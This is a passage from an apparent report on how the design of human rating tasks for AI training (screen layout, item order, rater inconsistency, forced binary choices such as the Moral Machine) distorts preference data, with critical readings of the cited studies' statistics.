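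Discussion does reduce the independent information in the labels. If 1,000 raters work in groups of five, and discussion raises the correlation between members' judgments to 0.5 (an invented figure), they provide as much information as about 333 independent raters, according to the survey statistics formula used earlier. A developer can make up for that loss by hiring more raters, but hiring more would not correct a bias that comes from working alone.

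## The same content rated on another screen or another day

The layout of the screen can change a rater's answer. The evidence for this is more direct than the evidence on isolation, because it comes from people who labeled text for AI systems or scored chatbot replies. However, researchers collected it for their own projects, so the effects may be larger or smaller on commercial platforms.

### Five screens for the same tweets

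In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 Americans on Prolific label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language in late 2022. Everyone first read the same definitions and examples. Hate speech meant language that expresses hatred toward a group or is meant to humiliate its members. Offensive language meant language that some people would find highly offensive but that falls short of hate speech. A tweet could contain both.

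The researchers randomly assigned each rater to one of five versions of the task. The simplest showed the tweet with both labels and "neither" on a single screen, and raters could tick one label or both. In two other versions, raters judged the tweet for one label on the first screen and for the other on the second, with the order reversed between versions. In the last two, raters went through all their tweets (up to 50) for one label, then through the same tweets again for the other. Each version produced about 9,000 labels, three per tweet.

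| Version | Labeled offensive | Labeled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| One screen with both labels | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Two passes through the tweets, hate speech first | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Two passes through the tweets, offensive language first | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Raters applied each label least often when both categories appeared on a single screen. Kern and colleagues suggest that raters may have ticked the first box that fit and moved on, or that seeing the categories together may have made them treat the two as alternatives. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the single screen always listed hate speech first. The researchers say they should have included a version with the order reversed.

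In the two-pass versions, each label was more common when raters looked for it in the first pass. They may have been tired or bored by the second, although Kern and colleagues did not test this. When the two questions alternated, their order changed the share of offensive-language labels by only 0.3 points, compared with 4.6 in the two-pass versions. Asking about hate speech first still raised its share by 1.4 points, compared with 1.7 in the two-pass versions. Kern and colleagues report the 1.4-point difference as highly significant (t = 5.93), but a rough calculation from the percentages and the number of labels gives a t of only about 2.

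An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, published in 2022, also compared a single screen with split ones. There the single screen produced *more* offensive-language labels (40.0%, against 35.4% and 33.8%). So a developer can expect the layout to affect the labels but can't predict in which direction, and there is no standard correction to apply.

### What models learned from each screen

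Kern and colleagues then trained a separate set of BERT models on each version's labels, using 2,250 of the tweets for training and the other 750 for testing. BERT is a small language model from 2018 that is common in text classification. Their main score was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of "yes" labels and the share of "no" labels that a model gets right, so guessing scores 50%. When they tested on labels from all five versions together, the models for offensive language scored between 77.2% and 80.2%, and those trained on single-screen labels scored lowest. The models for hate speech scored between 68.1% and 70.4%.

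Surprisingly, models did no better on test labels from their own version of the screen than on labels from the others. They should have done better on their own if each version had led them to learn a different idea of what counts as offensive. But the version did have some effect on the models' predictions. The table gives the agreement on offensive language, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

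| Versions compared | Raters' majority labels | Models' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Single screen and any other version | 0.63 to 0.66 | 0.68 to 0.75 |
| Any two of the other four versions | 0.70 to 0.74 | 0.86 to 0.90 |

With three raters per tweet, majority labels would differ somewhat even between two groups using the same screen, so the first column mixes random error with effects of the layout. Training on thousands of labels smooths out random error, and the models trained on the four split versions agreed closely with one another. The models trained on single-screen labels agreed less closely with them, as one would expect if the single screen had introduced a shared bias. For hate speech, no version produced models that differed from the rest in this way.

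These models learned to sort tweets into categories, which is simpler than learning a reward from comparisons, and the study covers only English tweets and American raters. Kern and colleagues found no version of the screen clearly better than the rest, and they suggest using several in one project so that no single version's bias affects all the data. They suggest the same for test data, because a model's measured performance also depended on which version was used to collect the test labels.

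### What came just before

A rater's judgment of one item can also depend on the item before it. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, by Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, found this in three datasets by checking whether successive ratings were correlated. A bad item could lower the next item's score, or raise it by making the next item look better in comparison. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), participants each judged 20 pairs of chatbot replies, either as text or as audio. Their ratings also depended on which reply came first, how long the replies were and how far into the session the rater was.

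Showing each rater the items in a different order spreads order effects over different items. This doesn't prevent the effects, but it turns a shared bias into random error. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), a course for survey researchers, recommends varying the order in this way. It also recommends trying out the instructions on a few people first, keeping definitions on the screen, avoiding questions that ask two things at once, and recording how long each item takes.

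The course also warns about a newer practice, in which an AI fills in a label and a person only checks it. In one example, a table gives a company's emissions as 533, an AI extracts 523, and the rater must judge whether the AI is correct. Checking is faster than labeling from scratch, but raters may accept a label they would not have chosen themselves.

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter argued in 2024 that few AI researchers are trained in collecting data and that they should borrow from survey researchers, who are. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) describe RLHF as part survey, because it gathers and combines people's judgments, and part content moderation, because it determines what a model may say. They find that it falls short of established survey standards. For instance, developers don't define the population whose views they want or establish that a rating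 measures what they take it to measure.

Outsiders can rarely check how a particular company's screens affected its data. According to Lambert, no open model as of 2026 had come with fully open human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it.

### People who answer without an opinion

A different layout can shift a rater's opinion only if the rater has one. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many Americans gave close to random answers on several issues when asked the same political questions at different times. Converse concluded that they had no opinion on those issues and had answered anyway. Survey researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*.

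Ghafouri and colleagues, whose criteria for a genuine preference appeared in the background section, think that some RLHF data consists of non-attitudes. They sort raters' responses into four types and propose a different treatment for each:

- A *non-attitude* contains no information about the rater's values, so the developer should exclude it or give it little weight.
- A *constructed preference*, which the rater forms on the spot, contains some. The developer should improve the question and interpret the answer with caution.
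- A *measurement artifact* comes from a failure of the process, such as a rater who misunderstood the scale. The remedy is to fix the task or screen the raters.
- A *genuine preference* is suitable for training, even if the rater's view is not yet quite settled.

One answer can't reveal which type it is, so the paper proposes asking more than once and checking four kinds of consistency. The developer can repeat an item later, reword it, swap the order of the two replies, or compare the rater's answers to different items that concern the same value. For repeated items on a 100-point scale, a rater's consistency could be

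share of repeated items on which |first score − second score| ≤ 15

Answers that change when an identical item is repeated suggest a non-attitude, and answers that change with the wording suggest a constructed preference. This mapping is loose because someone torn between two real considerations may also change their answer to an identical question. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore also look at the content. For example, a person can have mixed feelings about a celebrity's character but is unlikely to have them about a routine greeting.

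### How often people contradicted themselves

Most preference datasets never show a rater the same thing twice, but Ghafouri and colleagues found two that come close. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot replies, and PluriHarms contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful requests to a chatbot were. The researchers used software to find pairs of items with similar meanings that the same person had scored, and counted the two scores as inconsistent if they differed by 15 points or more.

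| Dataset | Similar pairs | Inconsistent pairs | Median rater's share of inconsistent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 (19.9%) | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 (35.7%) | 36.7% |

The PRISM figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's appendix, which uses the same similarity threshold but counts 43,933 pairs, 54.9% of them inconsistent. The larger count may include pairs of different replies to the same message. Each of PRISM's 8,011 conversations opened with up to four replies, which make up to six pairs, so there could be as many as 48,066 such pairs. But scoring two different replies differently isn't inconsistent. The median rater's 56.4% is much closer to 54.9% than to 19.9%. If it was calculated from the larger set of pairs, it doesn't show that the typical person contradicts themselves.

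The PluriHarms total of 240 inconsistencies has a similar problem, because it appears to include about 106 cases in which the rater judged correctly by the paper's own criteria. All 673 cases come from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs the researchers judged one prompt to be worse. Under the criteria in the appendix, a rater who scored the worse prompt more than 15 points higher had judged correctly. The paper's stricter count of 78 strong inconsistencies, or 11.6% of cases, is more informative.

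### One greeting, three scores

Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs to 44 in which the message, the reply and the model were identical. The scores in these pairs differed by 35 points on average. In one case, someone wrote "Hello", the model replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and the same person scored that reply 10, 50 and 100.

The researchers classified 25 of the 44 pairs (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 (32%) as constructed preferences, four (9%) as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model received scores of 87 and 54. The researchers classified this pair as a constructed preference because a reader could find the answer either balanced or evasive. One of the artifacts was a reply that only repeated the user's message but scored 47 on one occasion and 1 on another.

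These percentages cover only pairs that the researchers selected because the scores differed, so they don't measure how often people contradict themselves on an identical item or what share of all ratings are non-attitudes. The researchers also counted every inconsistency about a greeting as a non-attitude largely because their method was to ask themselves whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content.

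The way PRISM collected its scores suggests another explanation. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people to chat with 21 models. After a participant's opening message, up to four models replied, and the participant scored each reply on an unnumbered slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The highest-scoring model continued the conversation, giving two replies for the participant to score at each turn.

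People scored each reply beside other replies. A plain greeting might earn 100 next to three garbled ones and much less next to a warmer one. The score also determined which model the person would talk to next, so someone with a favorite had a reason to score the others lower. A changed score may therefore reflect the competing replies on the screen rather than the lack of an opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues' analysis of the 44 pairs does not account for those competing replies.

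Some of the pairs may not come from separate occasions, although the paper describes them that way. In later turns, the two replies came from the same model and could be identical. One published example is a message of thanks followed by a reply about investing money, an exchange that few people would have word for word in two conversations. If the identical replies appeared together, the participant may have scored one and ignored the other. In four of the published examples, one score is exactly 50, which could mean that the participant never moved that slider, if sliders started in the middle.

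PRISM is public and includes the scores of the competing replies, so anyone could check whether the greeting scored lower when the other replies were better. Until someone does, the 44 pairs are weak evidence of non-attitudes. *Consistency is Key* (2023) supports the general point better. It reports that raters who were deliberately given the same items again in four language tasks often rated them differently.

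### The same request in other words

The PluriHarms prompts didn't compete with one another in this way, so they are a better test of how wording affects ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three of the seven pairs to be the same request in different words. People's two scores for these pairs were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a similar request in other technical terms.

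The averages tell a different story from the individual scores.

| Pair judged equivalent | Average harm scores | Raters more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Manipulating a nuclear reactor | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

More than a fifth of raters changed their minds substantially about the app, but they moved in both directions, and the average hardly changed. A reward model trained on enough such labels would learn nearly the same harm score from either wording. Only the ratings of the reactor prompts shifted in one direction, by about 15 points, and those two prompts are arguably not equivalent. One asks how to raise reactivity while ignoring alarms, and the other asks how to maximize power output, which sounds less like sabotage. A single researcher decided which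 pairs were equivalent, and the paper says independent checks would strengthen the result.

The researchers also ran their own small survey, with 15 participants and two reworded pairs. Only one pair showed a significant shift. So the evidence that wording shifts the average harm score, which would mislead a reward model, comes from one pair in each study.

### Whether inconsistent raters are more lenient

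Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistency lowers harm ratings as well as adding random error. Developers could reduce the random error by collecting more labels, but that wouldn't remove the bias. When the researchers split the PluriHarms raters at the median for consistency, the more consistent half rated content 13.2 points more harmful on average. The correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65.

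This result doesn't rest on repeated or reworded items. The researchers sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of a rater's scores within a theme ÷ variance expected in random batches of that rater's scores

A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Most raters' ratios were below 1. But prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in severity, and a rater who notices the differences will get a higher ratio. Suppose five prompts about explosives range from a request for bomb instructions to a question about the history of mining. One rater scores them 90, 95, 100, 95 and 90, and another scores them 95, 80, 50, 20 and 5. If the two use the scale alike on other topics, the second rater will have a higher ratio and a much lower average (50 against 94), even if both would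 repeat every score exactly a week later.

Some of the 13-point gap could therefore reflect the difference between people who condemn a whole topic and people who judge each request. The paper's results on the causes of inconsistency fit this reading. Raters' age, politics, education and other traits explained almost none of the variation, while the theme explained far more of it than the individual rater did. But some themes may simply contain a wider range of prompts.

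The most quoted result comes from Ghafouri and colleagues, who report that removing inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They repeatedly drew five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most scored it above 50. According to the appendix, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when only consistent raters were included, and for 11 when only inconsistent raters were. Seventeen is 18.6% of about 91 prompts, whereas the two counts together, 28, are 18.6% of about 150. If the 18.6% figure combines both counts, it overstates the effect of removing inconsistent raters.

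Verdicts near the dividing line can change with almost any change of raters, so a fair comparison for the 11 reversals would remove a random half of the raters and count how many verdicts changed. The paper also did not test whether filtering improves a trained reward model, which it calls an open question. A developer who filtered by this ratio would probably get a stricter model, since the remaining raters gave higher harm scores, but would not know whether it was more accurate.

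### Inattention and better noise models

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone doesn't explain why raters contradict themselves, because inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks and are steady on clear-cut items, and because it varies with wording and content. However, they don't give separate figures for those raters. Attention checks are also easy to pass. The one in *Same Words, Different Judgments* only required people to prefer a coherent reply to a nonsensical one. Someone who passes it may still move the slider arbitrarily when yet another greeting appears, and it is hard to tell whether that person has no opinion or has stopped caring. The difference may not matter for training, because the score is uninformative either way.

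Statisticians might object that better models of noise can handle all this without a new theory of preferences. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, set out such a model. At its simplest, it says that

recorded label = true label + difficulty of the item + habits of the rater + circumstances of the moment

A fuller version lets the true label differ from person to person, which suits questions of value. Chew and colleagues applied the framework to a dataset in which raters judged whether one sentence follows from another, and found evidence of each source of variation.

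Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist but say that a single noise term would hide the differences between the four types of response, which call for different actions. A developer should discard a non-attitude but reword the question behind a constructed preference. They add that standard noise models handle inconsistency badly if it leans toward leniency. The first argument is persuasive, but the second depends on the 13-point gap, which may have another cause.

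If every rater uses the same screen, its effect is part of every label, and no noise model or other analysis of the labels can separate it from the truth. Neither side of this exchange stresses this limit. Kern and colleagues could detect the effect of the single screen only because they had collected labels on four others.

### Tests a data collector could afford

The cheapest check is to have raters label some items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, in another session if possible and otherwise at least 20 items later. In their example, five raters label 2,000 items each at 50 cents per label, which costs $5,000. Repeating 5% of the items adds 500 labels, or $250.

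The suggested minimum of 15 to 20 repeated items per rater is enough for a dataset-wide estimate but not for judging individuals. A rater who agrees with their earlier answer on 16 of 20 items has an observed consistency of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. A platform that suspended accounts on that basis would lose many good raters.

Rewording needs no additional labels if half the raters see one wording and half see the other. Someone has to write the alternatives and check that they ask the same thing. The paper's estimate is two to four hours of skilled work for 1,000 pairs, or at most about 14 seconds per pair. That seems far too little, given how debatable the reactor prompts are.

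Randomizing which answer appears first takes almost no effort and can keep raters with no opinion from reversing the result. Suppose 60% of raters have a view and four in five of them prefer answer A, while the other 40% pick whichever answer they see first. If B always comes first, A wins only 48% of the comparisons and the reward model learns that people prefer B. If the order is random, A also gets half of the votes from raters without a view and wins 68%. That is lower than the 80% among raters with a view, but the reward model correctly learns that people prefer A.

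Developers who want to know more can have raters relabel 20% to 30% of the items after a week or two, and interview 10 to 20 raters about how they decide. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend these and the other checks at this level only for important datasets, because the full set adds at least 50% to the cost. They also suggest watching for unusually fast answers and letting raters say they are unsure.

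### Steady raters who disagree about "helpful"

These repeated and reworded questions will not reveal that raters understand the same word differently from one another if each rater is consistent. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each can give a response the same score every week and pass every consistency test. Psychologists who design tests call this a failure of *measurement invariance*, because the same question measures different things in different people.

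When raters disagree about how helpful a reply is, the remedy depends on whether they interpret "helpful" differently or disagree about what is good. Suppose two raters score a long factual reply to someone whose father has just died. One gives it 80 for its information about funerals, and the other gives it 30 for its coldness. If they only interpreted "helpful" differently, clearer instructions would bring their scores closer. If they interpreted it the same way but disagree about what a grieving person needs, averaging their scores would hide a difference in values, and the developer might do better to let users choose the kind of reply they want.

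A statistical method called *differential item functioning* can help find such cases. The analyst matches raters from two groups who give similar scores overall, then looks for items that the groups still score differently. If the groups agree on factual questions but diverge whenever a user is upset, they may be reading the criterion differently. A difference in values could produce the same pattern, so someone still has to ask the raters what they meant.

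Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend replacing broad criteria with specific ones, such as whether a reply is accurate, complete and clearly written. Specific criteria leave raters less room for interpretation, but like any guideline, they put more of the developer's own values into the labels. Splitting one judgment into several questions also changes the screen raters see. When Kern and colleagues asked about hate speech and offensive language separately, raters found more of both.

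## The Moral Machine: what a two-button choice leaves out

The Moral Machine, a website from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, showed visitors a self-driving car about to kill one of two groups and made them choose which group would die. Unlike the raters who looked for hate speech, who could tick "neither" if no label fit, visitors had to pick one of the two. They were members of the public playing an online game, not workers hired to train an AI. But researchers soon used their answers to build a system that makes such choices, and others still use the answers to judge language models.

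### Thirteen crashes in a session

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. In each dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. One group dies if the car stays on course, and the other dies if it swerves. Each group has one to five members, drawn from 20 types that include a girl, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal and a dog. The visitor reads "What should the self-driving car do?" and clicks on one of two pictures.

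Each session had 13 dilemmas. Twelve tested six attributes (species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status), with two dilemmas for each, and one was entirely random. In every dilemma, the site also varied which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. At the end, visitors saw a summary of whom they had spared and could share it on social media, so some may have chosen with an audience in mind.

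The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors also favored women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over the homeless, though less strongly. Some of these preferences conflict with the position of a German ethics commission, which said in 2017 that self-driving cars should make no distinction by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues warned of a strong backlash when a car sacrifices children, though they did not tell governments to follow the public's preferences.

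The visitors chose to take part, and the researchers describe them as close to the "internet-connected, tech-savvy population". A more representative sample would reduce that problem, but participants would still have only two options.

### From clicks to the effect of an attribute

The analysis estimates an *average marginal component effect* for each attribute. For age, this is the probability that a younger group is spared minus the probability that an older group is spared, averaged over everything else that varied. The estimate was 0.49. The age dilemmas always set a younger group against an older one, and exactly one group survived, so the two probabilities add up to 1. If p is the share of choices that spared the younger group, then

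effect = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

An effect of 0.49 therefore means that visitors spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time. The effect for staying on course instead of swerving was 0.06, which means visitors chose to stay on course 53% of the time. The site assigned the other attributes at random, so the younger group was no more likely than the older one to be in the car or in the path of a swerve, and their positions can't explain the difference.

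The size of an effect also depends on which pairs the site showed. In the paper's supplement, Awad and colleagues mention a few later dilemmas that set similar groups against each other, such as men against men, which they left out of the main results. They expected that giving such pairs equal weight would halve the effects of age, sex, fitness, status and species, even though visitors' preferences would be the same.

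A visitor who thinks age should not matter can't say so, but can decide on other grounds, such as by always letting the car stay on course. If everyone did this, the measured effect of age would be zero. But if people who want no distinction lean slightly one way when they have to choose, the results will show an age preference that they don't endorse.

Suppose the site had asked about a hypothetical choice between locals and tourists. 80% of people want the car to ignore the difference, but when forced to choose, they spare the locals 55% of the time. The other 20% believe locals should come first and always spare them. Locals are then spared in 0.8 × 55 + 20 = 64% of choices, an effect of 0.28. The data shows a clear majority for sparing locals, although only a fifth of the population wants that. Even if the 80% had split evenly, locals would have been spared in 60% of choices.

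A population in which 64% firmly favor locals and 36% firmly favor tourists would produce the same 64%. Asking each person twice would help tell the two populations apart. If the undecided choose afresh each time, about 40% of the first population would spare the locals once and the tourists once, and nobody in the second would. The Moral Machine did ask about most attributes twice per session, but the two dilemmas differed in other ways, so a visitor with a firm view on age could still switch sides because another difference mattered more.

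### Adding "treat them equally"

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether the missing option mattered. Their main study had 2,352 participants, about half from the United States and half from Britain, and each sample roughly matched its country's population in age, sex and ethnicity. They had excluded another 647 people who failed attention checks, following a preregistered plan.

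Researchers asked people eight direct questions about how to program a self-driving car, instead of showing them crashes. They randomly assigned 1,129 people to a version with two answers per question, such as killing the elderly to save children or the reverse. The other 1,223 could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally.

With two answers, the results resembled those of the Moral Machine. For example, 87.7% chose to save women over men. With three answers, 97.9% chose to treat men and women equally. At most 2.1% of that group wanted women to come first, so roughly 86 in every 100 people in the two-answer group must have picked women when they would have picked equality if they could. This lean was far stronger than the one in the invented example. With three answers, about 80% also wanted children and the elderly treated equally. Equality was the most common answer to every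 question except whether to save more people over fewer.

In a second study, with 843 Americans, the third option was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering their personal features. Of the participants, 92.6% chose this option for sex, 88.8% for fitness and 84.7% for status. On lawfulness, however, 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as the number of people at risk, while the other's also depended on age, sex and status. Participants chose the first car 89.9% of the time. But this was also a forced choice, and because it bundled age, sex and status together, neither car matched the views of someone who wanted to favor children but not executives.

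### The reply

In their reply to Bigman and Gray, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues accepted that the method affects the answers and that visitors had no way to state a preference for equality. But they objected that the first two options said "kill", while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. They pointed out that the third option could just as accurately have described a car that indiscriminately kills children and elderly people. When the second study used blunter wording, the share choosing equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, which seemed to support their objection. Some of that drop could be due to the second study also recruiting its participants from a different website.

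The researchers also had unpublished data from visitors who agreed to answer more questions after the 13 dilemmas. These visitors saw a slider for each attribute, such as one with a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other. The middle meant equal treatment. Among 585,531 people, the slider answers confirmed strong preferences for humans, larger groups, the young and the law-abiding. For sex and fitness, where the researchers had already classed the preferences as weak, the most common answer was equality. The sliders and dilemmas clearly conflicted only on status. Visitors favored people of higher status in the dilemmas but most often chose equality on the slider. The researchers concluded that visitors might be unhappy if a car acted on that bias.

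The sliders were also a biased test, because each one started at a position estimated from the visitor's own forced choices. A person who had spared the young had to drag the slider back to the middle to choose equal treatment of young and old. Almost everyone moved at least one slider, but only about a third of them moved the least-used one. For each slider, the researchers also looked separately at the people who had moved it and found the same pattern, but people who adjust a number often stop too close to where it began.

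Despite the tone of their exchange, both teams found that most people don't want a car to consider sex, fitness or status, whether they answer a blunt question or move a slider. The dilemmas alone would have hidden this. The dispute over age is still open. About 80% chose equality when it was the only option that didn't mention killing. Slider answers favored the young, but the sliders started from choices that already did. Awad and colleagues allow that people may hold "fragmented, inconsistent preferences" about such questions, in which case each method constructs a somewhat different answer.

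### More than two answers to other dilemmas

Later studies have added options to other dilemmas. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added a compromise and a *reframed* option to 307 two-answer dilemmas. The reframed option changes the terms of the conflict, for instance by bringing in someone the dilemma had ignored. People chose one of the additions about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had picked at random from the four options. The compromise got 35% to 38% of choices, above the 25% expected by chance, while the reframed option got about 25%.

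On average, the 15 language models in the study chose an added option 41% of the time when people had written it and 82% of the time when GPT-5 had. For people, the gap was only two percentage points. The two sets of options belonged to different dilemmas, so the models' gap may not be due to authorship alone.

Binary questions also leave out the option of not deciding. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and models chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. With two answers available, 17.3% of people's responses went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% of the models' responses. When offered a coin flip, the models rarely took it, whereas people often expressed indecision. Training the models on a small number of human decisions made them express more indecision, but the cases in which they were undecided still did not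 match people's. A developer can train a model this way only if the human data includes "I can't decide" as an answer.

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) found the opposite in a similar medical setting, where models overwhelmingly chose to decide at random. The wording of the third option mattered there too. Several models chose it in 79.3% of trials when it read "decide randomly" and in 59.1% when it read "decline to choose". So wording still affects the answers when a question has an added option, as Awad and colleagues had argued about people.

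### A car that takes a vote

The Moral Machine began as a study of how people judge. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, which they presented at a conference in 2018, turned its data into a system that decides. Several of them had also worked on the Moral Machine. They used 18.25 million choices by 1.3 million people, whom they call voters, and proceeded in four steps:

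1. They collected each voter's choices, about 14 on average.
2. They described every outcome x by 23 numbers, such as how many girls or doctors it involves, and estimated a list of weights β for each voter. The probability that the voter prefers outcome x to outcome z is Φ(β·(x − z)), where Φ turns a number into a probability much as σ does in the Bradley–Terry model.
3. They averaged the weights of all the voters.
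4. In an emergency, the system scores each available outcome with the average weights and picks the highest.

In the last step, if the average weights favor locals even slightly, the system spares the locals every time the groups are otherwise equal. In the invented example, 64% of forced choices favor locals, but the car spares them in 100% of these cases, even though 80% of the population wanted it to ignore who was local.

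The paper reports that the averaged weights pick the same winner as a vote among the individual voter models 98.2% of the time for choices between two outcomes and 95.1% for choices among ten. This accuracy doesn't measure whether the models capture what the voters want, and the researchers say they had no way to check how the 1.3 million people would have voted. In a simulation with invented voters, 30 choices per voter gave the right winner 84.3% of the time, and the real voters had made about half as many.

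Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that visitors may have been poorly informed or hasty, but believe that averaging cancels out much of this noise. However, none of the voters had a third option, and averaging does not remove a bias they all share. Noothigattu and colleagues also concede that using sex and profession at all is contentious, and they intend the system only as a last resort, after technical solutions and the law have failed to settle the matter.

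*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) makes a more basic objection, that such a system treats survey data as a proxy for moral facts. A better questionnaire would answer the narrower complaint that the system misreports the views of the survey's respondents, but it would not answer this objection.

### The dataset in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the Moral Machine, mostly to judge language models and to test ways of combining preferences. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) compares the choices of models playing different personas with the human results. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) checks models that control robots against the results for particular countries. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) treats 137 countries as voters, each with weights from a Bradley–Terry model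 fitted to its residents' choices. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses the dataset alongside more than 200,000 comparisons from a project on AI alignment.

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) tested 75 versions of language models on the dilemmas. It calculated the nine effects for each version and measured their distance from the human effects, counting a smaller distance as better alignment. A tenfold increase in model size reduced the distance by about 21%.

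By this measure, a model that followed the German commission and ignored age would be at least 0.49 away from the human results, however well it matched them on everything else. Ignoring sex, fitness and status, as most of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted, would also increase the distance. The analysis can use only answers that pick one of the two outcomes, so a model gets no credit for saying that the groups deserve equal treatment. Takemoto notes that the benchmark is the aggregate preference of a mostly Western sample, not a universal moral standard. But because people had to choose between two options, a larger model may be getting closer to how they answer when their own view isn't one of them.

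### Nobody was in the car

The choices on the site and the answers people gave Bigman and Gray were all hypothetical. Psychologists have tested how well such answers match behavior, though not with crashes. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, put people in front of two cages of mice. A machine would soon give a painful shock to the five mice in one cage unless the participant pressed a button to send the shock to the single mouse in the other. The shocks were fake, but the participants did not know that.

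Of the 192 people who faced the cages, 84% pressed the button. Of the 83 who only read about the situation, 66% said they would. People were about twice as likely to refuse on paper (34%) as in the laboratory (16%). Participants' answers to standard written dilemmas did not predict who would press the button, although they partly predicted how people felt about the decision.

Shocking mice is very different from killing pedestrians, and some participants may have doubted that the shocks were real. Plunkett and Greene (2019) objected that researchers use such dilemmas mainly to learn how people think, and that predicting behavior was never their best use. Their objection supports using the dilemmas in psychology, but it doesn't justify a developer treating the answers as instructions for a machine.

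*What We Say and What We Do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012) found a less flattering gap between imagined and real choices. Participants could keep money by letting someone else receive electric shocks. Those who believed the shocks were real kept more than people who only imagined the choice said they would. The imagined answers moved closer to the real behavior as the researchers added detail to the scenario, and the Moral Machine's cartoon figures provide very little.

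People's real behavior is not necessarily a better guide for a car than their answers to the Moral Machine. A driver whose brakes fail has a fraction of a second to react and may act from panic. An answer given calmly at a desk is more like the decision of an engineer, who chooses months ahead and for everyone. But a visitor who sacrifices the passengers with a click has not had to buy the car or put a child in the back seat, and may choose differently when they do.

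## Changing the question without changing the goal: comparisons of delivery routes

Nobody knows what visitors to the Moral Machine wanted, so researchers could only compare one way of asking with another. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, avoided this problem by giving participants a goal. They taught participants the scoring rules of a simple delivery game, checked that everyone understood the rules, and asked which of two routes was better. They changed the screen, the training or the question between groups but kept the rules the same, so different goals could not explain any differences in the groups' answers.

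The researchers also trained systems on the answers, so this evidence comes from AI training itself. But the task was a toy game, and each of the main experiments had between 27 and 124 participants.

### A van with a known score

In the game, a van moves one square at a time across a grid, and the aim is to get the highest total score. Each move subtracts one point on ordinary road and two on brick. A coin adds one point and a roadblock subtracts one. Reaching the destination adds 50 points, hitting a sheep subtracts 50, and either one ends the game. The researchers designed the map so that bad driving is obvious but the best route often isn't, as in many real tasks.

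Participants first drove the van on practice maps. They then saw pairs of short routes side by side, mostly three moves long. The standard question was "Which path do you prefer?", and participants could pick a route or answer "can't tell". The researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers. Afterward, they removed the data of anyone who did badly on a quiz about the rules or had preferred a route that hit a sheep to one that didn't.

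### Points so far, or points thrown away

A system that learns from these comparisons needs an assumption about how people make them. The usual one is that people add up the points on each route. This sum is the *partial return*, so called because the route is only part of a game:

partial return = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

Here r₁ is the score for the first move, and so on. The partial return then takes the place of the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula:

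P(A preferred to B) = σ(partial return of A − partial return of B)

Alternatively, people may judge how well the van is driving. *Regret* is the number of points a route gives up compared with the best possible play:

regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end))

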